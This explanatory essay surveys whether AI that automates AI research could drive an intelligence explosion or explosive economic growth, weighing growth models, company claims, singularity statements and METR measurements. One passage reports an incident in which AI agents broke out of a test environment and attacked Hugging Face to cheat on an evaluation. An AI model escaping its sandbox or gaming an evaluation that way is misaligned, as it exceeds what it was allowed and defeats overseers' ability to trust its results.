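The feedback loop has clearly started in a weak sense, because AI now does much of the work of building AI. The most-cited figures come from AI companies. GovAI reports Anthropic's claim that in August 2026 its AI systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. No outsider has confirmed either claim, and both companies benefit from appearing to be ahead.

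AI can do a large share of the work without making progress much faster. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74% as long, so progress would be about 35% faster. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half the work. But this calculation is crude, because AI also speeds up much of the work that people still lead.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain acceleration without more human researchers or more computing power. They follow an increase in AI capabilities around the loop, in three steps:

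1. More capable AI increases the effective amount of research.
2. More research produces more efficient algorithms.
3. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable.

Each step has an elasticity, the percentage by which the result rises when the input rises by 1%. If the product of the three elasticities is above 1, each pass through the loop produces a larger gain than the one before.

The measure of capabilities is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The second elasticity is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, estimated from the relationship between computing power and scores on the index. Acceleration therefore sustains itself if one extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

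They compare this threshold with the record of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points averages about 9% per point. An average of 15% would require a more than ninefold gain.

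The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think staff overestimated their gains, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4% per point over the same 16 points. But the average may hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect per point is increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

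Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the paper that GovAI summarises. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They ask what would happen if AI did all the research, rather than how strong the feedback is now. They cite central estimates of the returns to research of between about 1.2 and 1.9, according to 董's report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. With returns above 1, full automation would make progress accelerate. If such returns continued, the pace could increase tenfold in about a year and a half, so that a year of today's progress would take about five weeks.

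The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Chan and colleagues put the returns at 1.2 to 1.9, while Cunningham and colleagues set what appears to be the same quantity at 1. Raising it to 1.2 lowers the threshold in Cunningham's calculation from 15% to about 13%, and raising it to 1.9 lowers the threshold to about 8%, just below the 9% that the staff estimates imply. The same evidence could therefore mean that AI is well short of self-sustaining acceleration or that it has just reached it, depending on the value of the returns, which researchers have estimated only roughly and from human research. The first reading is better for now, because the fourfold gain is so doubtful.

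The forecast of a tenfold increase is much less certain than either calculation because it assumes that returns measured while research effort grew by ordinary amounts would still hold with a workforce a thousand times larger. The researchers who made the forecast warn that shortages of hardware, the difficulty of automating everything, and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

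Other evidence from the companies shows that AI is getting better at research, but not how much this speeds up progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI could have used the same chips to run experiments, so this shows how much it values the models' help. In the companies' own tests, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for a well-defined optimisation problem, but they often failed at complex debugging.

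Forecasts differ widely. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of "effective compute" (computing power combined with better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, gave an 8% chance. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a chance of 60% or more that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. These are forecasts of different events, because AI could build its successor without people but no faster than people would, if experiments and training take most of the time.

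*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, reports no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or level off. It warns that new data may not settle the question, because people with different assumptions about how AI research works will interpret the data differently. Ord's mathematics supports this warning, since no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training new models. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) says that design cycles are getting shorter, with people still involved, but gives no figure for their length.

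## Whether AI could make the whole economy accelerate

For the world economy to accelerate, higher total output has to feed back into faster growth. AI that improves AI isn't enough, because that doesn't by itself build houses or care for patients. This feedback existed when bigger harvests fed more people and more people had more ideas, but falling birth rates ended it. If AI systems could do the work of people, an economy could spend its output on building more of them, and they would produce more output and more ideas.

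Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gave the first full statement of this argument. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had put the chance of transformative AI at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100, and she defined it as AI that makes the world economy grow by 20 to 30% a year. Davidson asked whether economics gave good reasons to dismiss such estimates. He called growth of gross world product above 30% a year "explosive". At 30%, output doubles in about 2.6 years and grows almost fourteenfold in a decade. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use the same threshold but measure growth from the previous peak, so a quick recovery from a disaster doesn't count.

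### Workers that output can buy

A production function is a formula for how much an economy produces from its inputs. A common one is

Y = A · K^0.3 · L^0.7

where *Y* is output, *A* is technology, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, and *L* is the number of workers. Doubling the machines while the number of workers stays the same raises output by only 23%, because each worker has more machines than they can use well. Doubling both machines and workers doubles output, since the economy could simply copy every factory along with its staff and use the same ideas in each.

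Economists call an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable, because people can invest part of what they produce. Labour was accumulable in farming societies but no longer is. If AI systems could do everything workers do, *L* would become another kind of machine, and the formula would shrink to

Y = A · M

where *M* is the stock of machines of every kind, including AI workers. Doubling *M* doubles output, which is already enough for steady growth without any new ideas.

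New ideas make growth accelerate. In the long run, Jones's equation makes technology rise with research effort raised to the power λ/β, where λ allows for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of 0.32 for this ratio from Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy, so doubling research eventually raises *A* by about 25%. Let *d* be the exponent on the physical inputs that an economy can accumulate. Growth accelerates if

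d + λ/β > 1

With λ/β at 0.32, *d* has to be larger than 0.68. The table applies the condition to the production function above.

| Share of human work that machines can do | *d* | Ideas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Half | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.32 |

The total in the top row is an overestimate, because a richer country with a fixed population can't buy proportionally more research. Much of the extra money goes on higher wages for the same researchers. Even so, the total is well below 1, which fits the steady growth of the last century. If machines do all the research, the total passes 1 when they can also do about 54% of other work.

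Increasing returns alone could take a long time to matter. Once machines do everything, each doubling of their number raises the growth rate by about a quarter. If the stock of machines initially grew at 3% a year, then by the formula for the time left, it would become infinite in 1 / (0.32 × 0.03), or about 104, years. Output growth would take around ninety years to reach 30%.

The wait could be much shorter if AI workers are cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu show this with a model that has no technological progress at all. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

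cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where *s* is the share of output that people save and invest. They estimate the cost at about $15,000, from the price of computing in 2023 and a guess that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. The economy would then need to save about 20% of its output, which is ordinary for a Western country.

That result is sensitive to its assumptions. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, an AI worker costs $150,000, and the economy would have to save everything it produces. Cheaper chips would eventually solve this problem. The price of a given amount of computing was halving about every two and a half years, so a tenfold underestimate of the computing needed would mean a delay of about eight years. But the calculation leaves out the robots that AI would need for physical work, and it ignores depreciation. If capital lost 30% of its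 value each year, the required saving rate would double to 40%. That depreciation rate is probably more realistic for chips, because Erdil and Besiroglu assume that a chip runs for about three years.

### From "plausible" to even odds

Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively gave it a 30% chance if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. He also found stagnation highly plausible, because slower population growth would eventually mean fewer new researchers.

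One of his arguments doesn't depend on a theory of growth. The growth rate of the world economy has risen a great deal over history for reasons that economists don't fully understand, so 120 years of steady growth can't rule out another rise. That is a sensible reason to put the chance above zero, but it doesn't help much in estimating how large it is.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work, and they call any figure below 20% unreasonably low. But in their introduction, they give about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen by 2100. The two estimates are consistent only if near-complete automation this century is almost certain.

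Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections and judge each one "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. These judgments are consistent with even odds of explosive growth, because small chances add up. If nine independent objections each had a 7 or 8% chance of being decisive, at least one would be decisive about half the time. They point out, however, that the objections are not independent. For example, if many AI systems working together are very good at solving problems, they would probably find ways around several obstacles at once.

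### The 2026 model and its threshold

These models treat technology as one quantity, but progress is much faster in some fields than in others, and one field can help another. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips allow more software research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore models a network of research sectors.

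One model of AI-driven growth has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. Neither loop has to be strong enough alone, so growth could become explosive even if AI software could not sustain an intelligence explosion by itself.

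In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and just 5% of tasks in other sectors produces a mathematical singularity within six years. Growth becomes infinite at that point, so the result can't be a literal forecast.

The 5% figure is far below the 54% in the simple calculation above, probably because ideas get harder to find much more slowly in computing than in the economy as a whole. A loop that runs through computing therefore needs less from other sectors. The result depends on recent trends in AI continuing under very different conditions. "Full automation of software research" is also a demanding assumption, since people still set the research priorities at AI companies. Davidson and colleagues say that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if task automation advances fast enough.

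### Tasks that resist automation

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) makes the most influential objection, which is that the tasks hardest to improve can hold back growth if the economy can't do without them, however fast everything else gets better. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol noticed that as manufacturing became more productive, services such as teaching and live music became relatively expensive and took up more of people's spending.

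Suppose AI automates the tasks that now take up nine tenths of all working time. The remaining tasks, which might include nursing and judging court cases, are still essential, and the people doing them are no more productive than before. If everyone whose work was automated moves to these tasks, ten times as many people can do them. Output can then rise tenfold, but no further, because each unit still needs as much of this human work as before. If the change takes 20 years, growth averages about 12% a year over that period, and then the effect ends. For growth to average 30% a year, the whole change would have to happen in less than nine years.

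Erdil and Besiroglu reply that few tasks are indispensable in this strict sense. People could use more of what AI makes cheap and less of what remains scarce, perhaps by taking better medicines and spending fewer days in hospital. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily they can do this. At zero, they can't do it at all. If *f* is the share of work that AI can't do and σ is the elasticity, output rises by a factor of

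(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

The table gives the resulting increase in output, assuming that automated work becomes unlimited and people move freely to the remaining tasks.

| Share of work AI can't do | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 1/3 | Elasticity 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 2.8-fold | 4-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold | 8-fold | 16-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 32-fold | 100-fold |

Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States, so they regard 1/3 as pessimistic. But those estimates come from ordinary changes in the mix of machines and workers, and may not apply when one kind of work is free and another is as scarce as ever. Even a hundredfold increase over 20 years falls short of explosive growth, because it averages about 26% a year.

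Automated work would be limited at first. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force. If AI adds only nine times as much work as people already do, output can't rise more than tenfold, even with full automation.

The strongest reply to the bottleneck objection is that the last tasks to be automated bring the largest gains. In the strict case, where the elasticity is zero, if AI takes over 1% of the original tasks every year, output grows by about 1% in the first year. It grows by 2% a year when half the tasks remain, and by 10% when a tenth remain. Growth passes 30% only when about 3% of the tasks are left. So if full automation is possible and proceeds steadily, a long period of ordinary growth could come before explosive growth.

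However, automation may slow as the remaining tasks get harder. If AI takes over 2% of the remaining tasks each year, rather than 2% of the original ones, output grows by a steady 2% a year however few tasks are left. Aghion and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain how economies have automated more and more work without growing faster. They also apply it to research, where a few steps that machines can't do could prevent explosive growth in ideas.

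Some work may remain human because customers want it to. In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, notes that machines can already pour coffee, but customers in Washington pay for baristas who earn more than $17 an hour. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that people prefer to watch humans play chess, although computers play better, but they guess that such preferences cover only 5 to 10% of current tasks. Safety could also keep humans involved. If AI systems remain too unreliable to work unsupervised, or people don't trust them with important decisions, human supervisors become the bottleneck.

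### Nordhaus's tests

The two sides predict different splits of income between workers and the owners of machines. If machines can easily replace workers, most income should eventually go to the owners. If human work is a bottleneck, workers should keep a large share because that work stays scarce.

The economist William Nordhaus argued in a 2015 paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, that if computing were about to replace labour throughout the economy, several signs should appear first, including faster productivity growth, a rising share of income going to capital, and a rising share of computers and software in the capital stock. He found some of these signs but not others, and concluded that a singularity was not near.

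These tests are useful because they can fail, unlike many predictions of a singularity. But his data predate today's AI systems, and the signs can mislead. Capital's share of income can rise for reasons unrelated to automation, such as weaker competition between firms. And if automating the last tasks brings the largest gains, productivity growth could look ordinary until automation is nearly complete. A negative result is therefore good evidence that explosive growth has not begun, but weaker evidence about the next few decades.

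### Hammond's knife edge

Hammond also sees no reason to trust forecasts of explosive growth from models that depend so heavily on the value of *d*. In the simplest version, output is proportional to the stock of machines, so *d* is exactly 1. If *d* is slightly less than 1, diminishing returns eventually halt growth, while if it is slightly more, output goes to infinity.

The objection is stronger against predictions of infinite output than against predictions of decades of very fast growth. If *d* is 0.95, nobody has any new ideas, and the stock of machines initially grows at 30% a year, it will still be growing at about 21% a year after it has grown a thousandfold. With new ideas, growth accelerates at any *d* above 0.68 if λ/β stays at 0.32.

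Hammond doubts that AI will make the whole economy accelerate. Economists have estimated the return on research at its present scale, but an AI workforce would be far larger, and he expects the return to fall towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. This seems a better objection than the knife-edge one, but nobody has measured returns at that larger scale.

Davidson found that steady growth has a knife-edge problem too. In most models that try to explain technological progress, growth stays constant only if some parameter has exactly the right value. Otherwise growth speeds up without limit or fades away. Semi-endogenous models avoid this by assuming that population grows at a constant rate forever, which the United Nations does not expect. Davidson still thinks there is about a 75% chance that these models correctly explain recent growth.

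Hammond prefers models in which new products absorb the increasing returns. A successful pizzeria can invest its profits in making pizza more efficiently, but people eventually tire of pizza and want hamburgers, and better ways to make pizza don't necessarily help with hamburgers. Davidson examined a model of this kind by the economist Pietro Peretto, in which new firms divide up research spending and keep growth steady. The model implies that the number of firms should grow faster than the population, and that banning new firms would make output infinite. These results are odd, but Davidson allows that some similar market pressure may hold growth steady.

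### Land, energy, consumption and law

Growth at 30% a year would require more energy and land. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that people use about a thousandth of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and have built on about 1.5% of its habitable land. They infer that output could grow at least a hundredfold without using resources more efficiently, which would take less than 18 years at 30% a year. Physical limits therefore don't rule out a period of explosive growth, but the practical limit must be much lower, because building on all the habitable land would leave none for farms or forests.

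*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) warns that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment. More efficient technology might not prevent this, because people tend to make and buy more of a product when it takes less energy to make.

Building things also takes time. China's economy grew by around 10% a year for long periods and by about 15% in its best years. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that explosive growth would need only twice that 15% rate, and that AI would help. Hammond answers that China was catching up from a low base. People can survive accelerating from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, he says, but not from 60 to 600. China could copy factories and power stations that already existed elsewhere, whereas the richest countries would have to develop new ones.

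Hammond also thinks human consumption has limits. The comedian Jay Leno owns far more cars than most people, but he has the same 24 hours a day to drive them. Without consumers, an economy that kept building machines to build more machines would end up with industrial capacity that nobody used, much like empty cities. Erdil and Besiroglu partly answer this by arguing that raising everyone in a country to the living standards of its richest residents would multiply output many times without any new inventions. Computing power and military strength could also grow explosively even if consumption did not.

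They expect regulation to delay explosive growth but probably not to prevent it, because the economic and military rewards would be so large. Their historical example is Britain, which tried between the 1780s and the 1840s to stop skilled workers and industrial machines from leaving the country. Smugglers defeated the bans, and Britain repealed them. But Britain was trying to keep a technology from its rivals while using it freely at home, so the example is a weak guide to rules that would, for instance, require a doctor or judge to approve what an AI system does. Such rules could slow growth by preserving the bottlenecks, even without stopping AI everywhere.

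### Why the forecasts differ

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of several hundred. Tim Harford, an economist and columnist, compares some of them in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (2025). At the low end, the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next few years.

Acemoglu estimates AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of work that AI affects by the average saving on that work. In round numbers, if AI cuts the cost of 5% of all work by 15% over ten years, productivity rises by 0.75%, or less than 0.1% a year. The arithmetic is sound for a modest change, but the result depends on how much work AI can profitably take over within the decade, and it leaves out any effect of AI on the rate of invention.

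| Source | Forecast | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, reported by Harford | Adds about 0.1 points a year | AI makes a small share of work cheaper |
| ARK Invest, reported by Harford | 7% a year is plausible | Disruptive technologies spread quickly |
| Epoch AI, reported by Harford | Could exceed 20% a year | AI first meets certain preconditions |
| Hanson's 2001 model, reported by Erdil and Besiroglu | About 40% a year | Machines do most jobs, and growth keeps pace with computing |
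| Erdil and Besiroglu | Above 30% a year, with even odds this century | AI can do nearly all work |
| Davidson and colleagues | Singularity within six years, in a simulation | AI does all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere |

O'Neill and colleagues attribute most of the gap to what each group expects AI to become. Forecasters with high estimates assume that AI will match people at almost everything and improve itself. Those with low estimates mostly consider systems like GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and allow for slow adoption and limited demand. Even cautious forecasts vary with the speed of adoption. Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026) describes estimates by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, of productivity gains under slow, medium and fast adoption in seven economies.

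The economists whom Davidson cites did not expect explosive growth. In the most comprehensive survey he could find in 2021, their average forecast for growth in world output per person was 2.1% a year until 2100, and each was at least 90% confident that it would stay below 5%. They had seen data on growth between 1900 and 2000, but nothing about the longer acceleration or advanced AI. Nobody asked them directly about explosive growth, and they rated their own expertise at only about 6 out of 10. Their answers are good evidence of what economists expected if twentieth-century trends continued, but they don't show what the same economists would predict if AI could do nearly all the work.

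## AI as a new age or as a normal technology

People who say that AI begins a new age can mean changes of very different sizes. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky called AI "transformative" if it brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone, instead defines three levels. Narrowly transformative AI irreversibly changes one area of life, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI changes most of society, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. Only radically transformative AI brings change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Two people who predict "transformative AI" by the same date may therefore expect very different changes.

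Both definitions group the industrial revolution with any larger change. But people stayed in charge during the industrial revolution, whereas in Good's scenario machines take over inventing and perhaps decision-making. It helps to separate three sizes of turning point.

| Size | What would show it |
|---|---|
| One more general-purpose technology | Most industries use AI, but growth stays within its range since 1900 |
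| A change like the industrial revolution | Growth rises severalfold and stays there, or daily life changes as much as it did then |
| The end of human-led history | Machines make most discoveries and most important decisions |

### "We are in the singularity"

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. His evidence was that AI already surpassed people in many ways, that some scientists said it made them two or three times as productive, and that it was beginning to help with AI research. He expected intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s, but thought people would still love their families and swim in lakes. The future he described sounds more like the industrial revolution than the end of human-led history, although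 he also expected superintelligence.

Altman says the change feels undramatic because people soon take each new wonder for granted. He adds that the curve of progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. An exponential curve looks this way from every point, which weakens his claim that we have just passed an event horizon.

He went further on a podcast in July 2026, saying of the singularity, "This is the moment." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, connects the remark with an incident that month, when agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, replied that the agents were still working on a task people had given them, and that OpenAI could shut them down. They had not set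 their own goals or shown that they could sustain themselves. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) also rejects Altman's claim, on the grounds that AI can't yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter.

In January, Elon Musk told the Moonshots podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity" and called it a point of no return, LaPresse (2026) reports. His company xAI closed a $20 billion funding round at about the same time. Later that month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said that AI smarter than any human might arrive by the end of 2026, and in 2027 at the latest, according to The Star's *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here* (2026).

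Musk's forecasts have a poor record. Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, reports that in 2024 he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, by 2025, and then moved the date to 2026. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus traces such claims by Musk back to 2017. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus also complains that Altman's essay never defines "singularity". Musk could still be right this time, but he has said much the same thing for nine years, so his latest claim is little evidence of what changed in 2026.

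Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, was more cautious, saying we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports his remark alongside the others and points out that people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure.

### Clark's lecture at the IMF meeting

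On 17 October 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told finance officials at the International Monetary Fund's annual meeting in Bangkok that the singularity had begun. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) supports the claim with much more evidence than Altman or Musk offered. In a later newsletter, *Self-sustaining space economies*, Clark defines the singularity as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them.

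Clark first cites test scores as evidence. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions on subjects from chemistry to classical literature. The best AI system scored 8% when the test appeared in January 2025, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.7% in October 2026. On FrontierMath, a set of hard problems written by mathematicians, the best score rose from 2% in November 2024 to 94%.

His most striking example is TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished problems from physicists around the world. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first scored in the high eighties, but it flagged some of the experts' answers as wrong. When the experts checked, they found subtle errors in several of their own calculations, and Astra's score rose to 98 percent, or 49 out of 50. Suvrat Raju, a physicist who commented on the results, knew of no individual who could solve a significant fraction of the problems without AI.

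The problems were unpublished, so Astra can't simply have remembered the answers. The result is good evidence that AI can do difficult theoretical work. However, someone had already chosen each problem and worked out that it had a definite answer, and choosing the problem can be the hardest part of real research.

It is less clear that progress has become too fast to understand. No mathematician in 1950 could follow all of mathematics either, and most people have never followed any of it. Clark needs to specify whose understanding counts. If he means that specialists can't keep up in their own field, mathematics may be approaching that point, because he says people now spend time decoding what AI systems have proved.

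Clark also said that Anthropic had simulated several possible economies, and that in one of them US output reached $44 trillion by 2030. *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) compares this with current output of just over $30 trillion. Growth would have to average nearly 10% a year for four years, a rate that doubles output every seven or eight years. That is about as fast as China grew while it was catching up with richer countries, and only a third of the usual threshold for explosive growth. By this figure, Clark's singularity would be a change like the industrial revolution.

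The simulation assumes that AI can do a broad range of tasks on its own and that businesses adopt it quickly. Its results show what would follow from fast adoption, but they are not evidence that adoption will be fast.

### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, argue that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less. They ask readers to imagine everything from 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The three years from the start of the Manhattan Project to the bombing of Hiroshima would take less than four months, and the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis about 31 hours, but people would still need as long as ever to think, argue and pass laws.

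Their calculation starts with the number of AI workers that companies can run. Computing power for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year. Better software also reduces the computing power needed to run an AI worker of a given ability to about a tenth each year. Together these trends multiply the number of AI workers by about 25 a year, while the number of human researchers grows by roughly 4%. AI research effort is therefore growing more than 500 times as fast as human research effort.

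Rapid growth in AI research makes little difference while AI's contribution is tiny, but that can change quickly. If AI does 1% as much research as people do and its output grows 25-fold a year, it will do 25% as much as people after one year and more than six times as much after two.

Jones's equation for ideas gives a rough estimate of how much research it would take to fit a century of discoveries into a decade. At 4% a year, the research workforce grows about 50-fold over an ordinary century. If doubling the number of researchers doubles the output of ideas, making the same discoveries ten times faster requires a workforce ten times larger at every stage. It would start at ten times today's size and end the decade at about 500 times. If λ, the allowance for duplicated work, is 0.5, the workforce has to be a hundred times larger at every stage, and it ends at about 5,000 times today's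 size. Growth of 25-fold a year would pass that figure in less than three years.

If AI matched human researchers and the trends continued, the supply of thinking probably wouldn't be the obstacle, but both are big assumptions. The calculation also treats research as thinking alone, and a drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however many researchers read the results. Tenfold progress is much easier to imagine in software and mathematics than in medicine.

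If income kept pace with technology, this would be a very large turning point. At 1.7% a year, American income per person rises about 5.4-fold in a century. To rise that much in ten years, it would have to grow about 18% a year.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's reply

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to be closer to electricity. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they use the title phrase to describe AI today, predict its foreseeable future, and advise on how to treat it. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, stresses that they never called AI boring or unimportant. They reject the idea that AI is becoming something like a separate species, with goals and powers of its own.

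*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a talk by Narayanan, separates three processes that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods and more capable models, innovation turns these into products, and diffusion spreads the products through the economy. The slides give large language models as an example of invention and an AI code editor as an example of innovation. A model can pass a test and still not be good enough to build a useful product on. For example, a model that gets each step of a job right 95% of the time will finish a 20-step job without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

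Diffusion is even slower where mistakes can cause serious harm. A software company once sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Experiences like this make hospitals and regulators careful. Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption in such fields lags decades behind what the technology can do. They also pointed out in 2025 that many American adults had quickly taken up generative AI but used it for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

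Their main historical comparison comes from *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David. The first public power stations in London and New York opened in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another two decades to reach half.

Factory owners had good reasons to delay switching from steam to electricity. Their existing factories still worked, and they did not want to scrap them. Electricity also had to become cheaper, and engineers had to learn what it was good for. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, so machines had to stand near a shaft, and the whole system had to turn even when workers needed only one machine. Separate electric motors let managers arrange machines in the order of the work and put them in light single-storey buildings.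 David attributes about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to this change.

Unlike factory motors, a new AI model needs no new building, so a company can start using it the day it comes out. But the company still has to decide who checks the work, who is responsible for errors and which jobs to reorganise. David's case is a better guide to how long these decisions take than to how quickly people start using a chatbot.

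The comparison with electric motors is weakest inside AI companies, which can immediately use each new model to help develop the next. Slow adoption in hospitals would do little to slow that process. AI capable of working as a manager or engineer might also do some of the reorganising needed for its own adoption, which electric motors could not do. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strong for the technology they describe, but much less certain for AI that could replace whole teams of people.

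They partly accept this. In 2025 they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with members of the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* is one in which AI automates AI research within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" existed, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it were deployed in the near future. They disagree mostly about whether strong AGI is coming soon.

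Kapoor and Narayanan's other updates have changed little. In a guide to the thesis, they found it "strange" that the release of a single model, GPT-5, should change people's minds about where AI is heading, according to a summary on 4o4-ai. Another summary, on daily.dev, reports that they see little room for compromise with *AI 2027* because the two sides make different assumptions about how technology affects society. In June 2026, their newsletter still described AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". An interviewer for Persuasion objected that year that something on the scale of electricity feels abnormal, even if it takes decades, and Narayanan agreed that people should take it seriously. The objection is fair, but it is more about the word "normal" than about their forecast.

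### What AI could do in 2026

METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, has risen quickly. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* reports that the time horizon of the best model METR had tested rose from 41 minutes at the end of 2024 to 2 hours 53 minutes a year later, doubling about every six months. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, but warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

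The tests had become too easy. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR (2026) would take a person eight hours or longer. Once a model succeeds at most of those, it fails too few tasks for researchers to tell whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200. All the tasks involve software, so a long horizon doesn't mean that AI can do two days of a nurse's work.

It also doesn't show how much AI helps the people who use it. In METR's experiment of early 2025, software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. In a later round, METR (2026) found that developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI, though the uncertainty range was from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less time. METR thinks the true gain may be much larger, because the experiment left out many of the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most.

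The clearest evidence of acceleration came in November 2026. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, where it could see unreleased models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research, though it said AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

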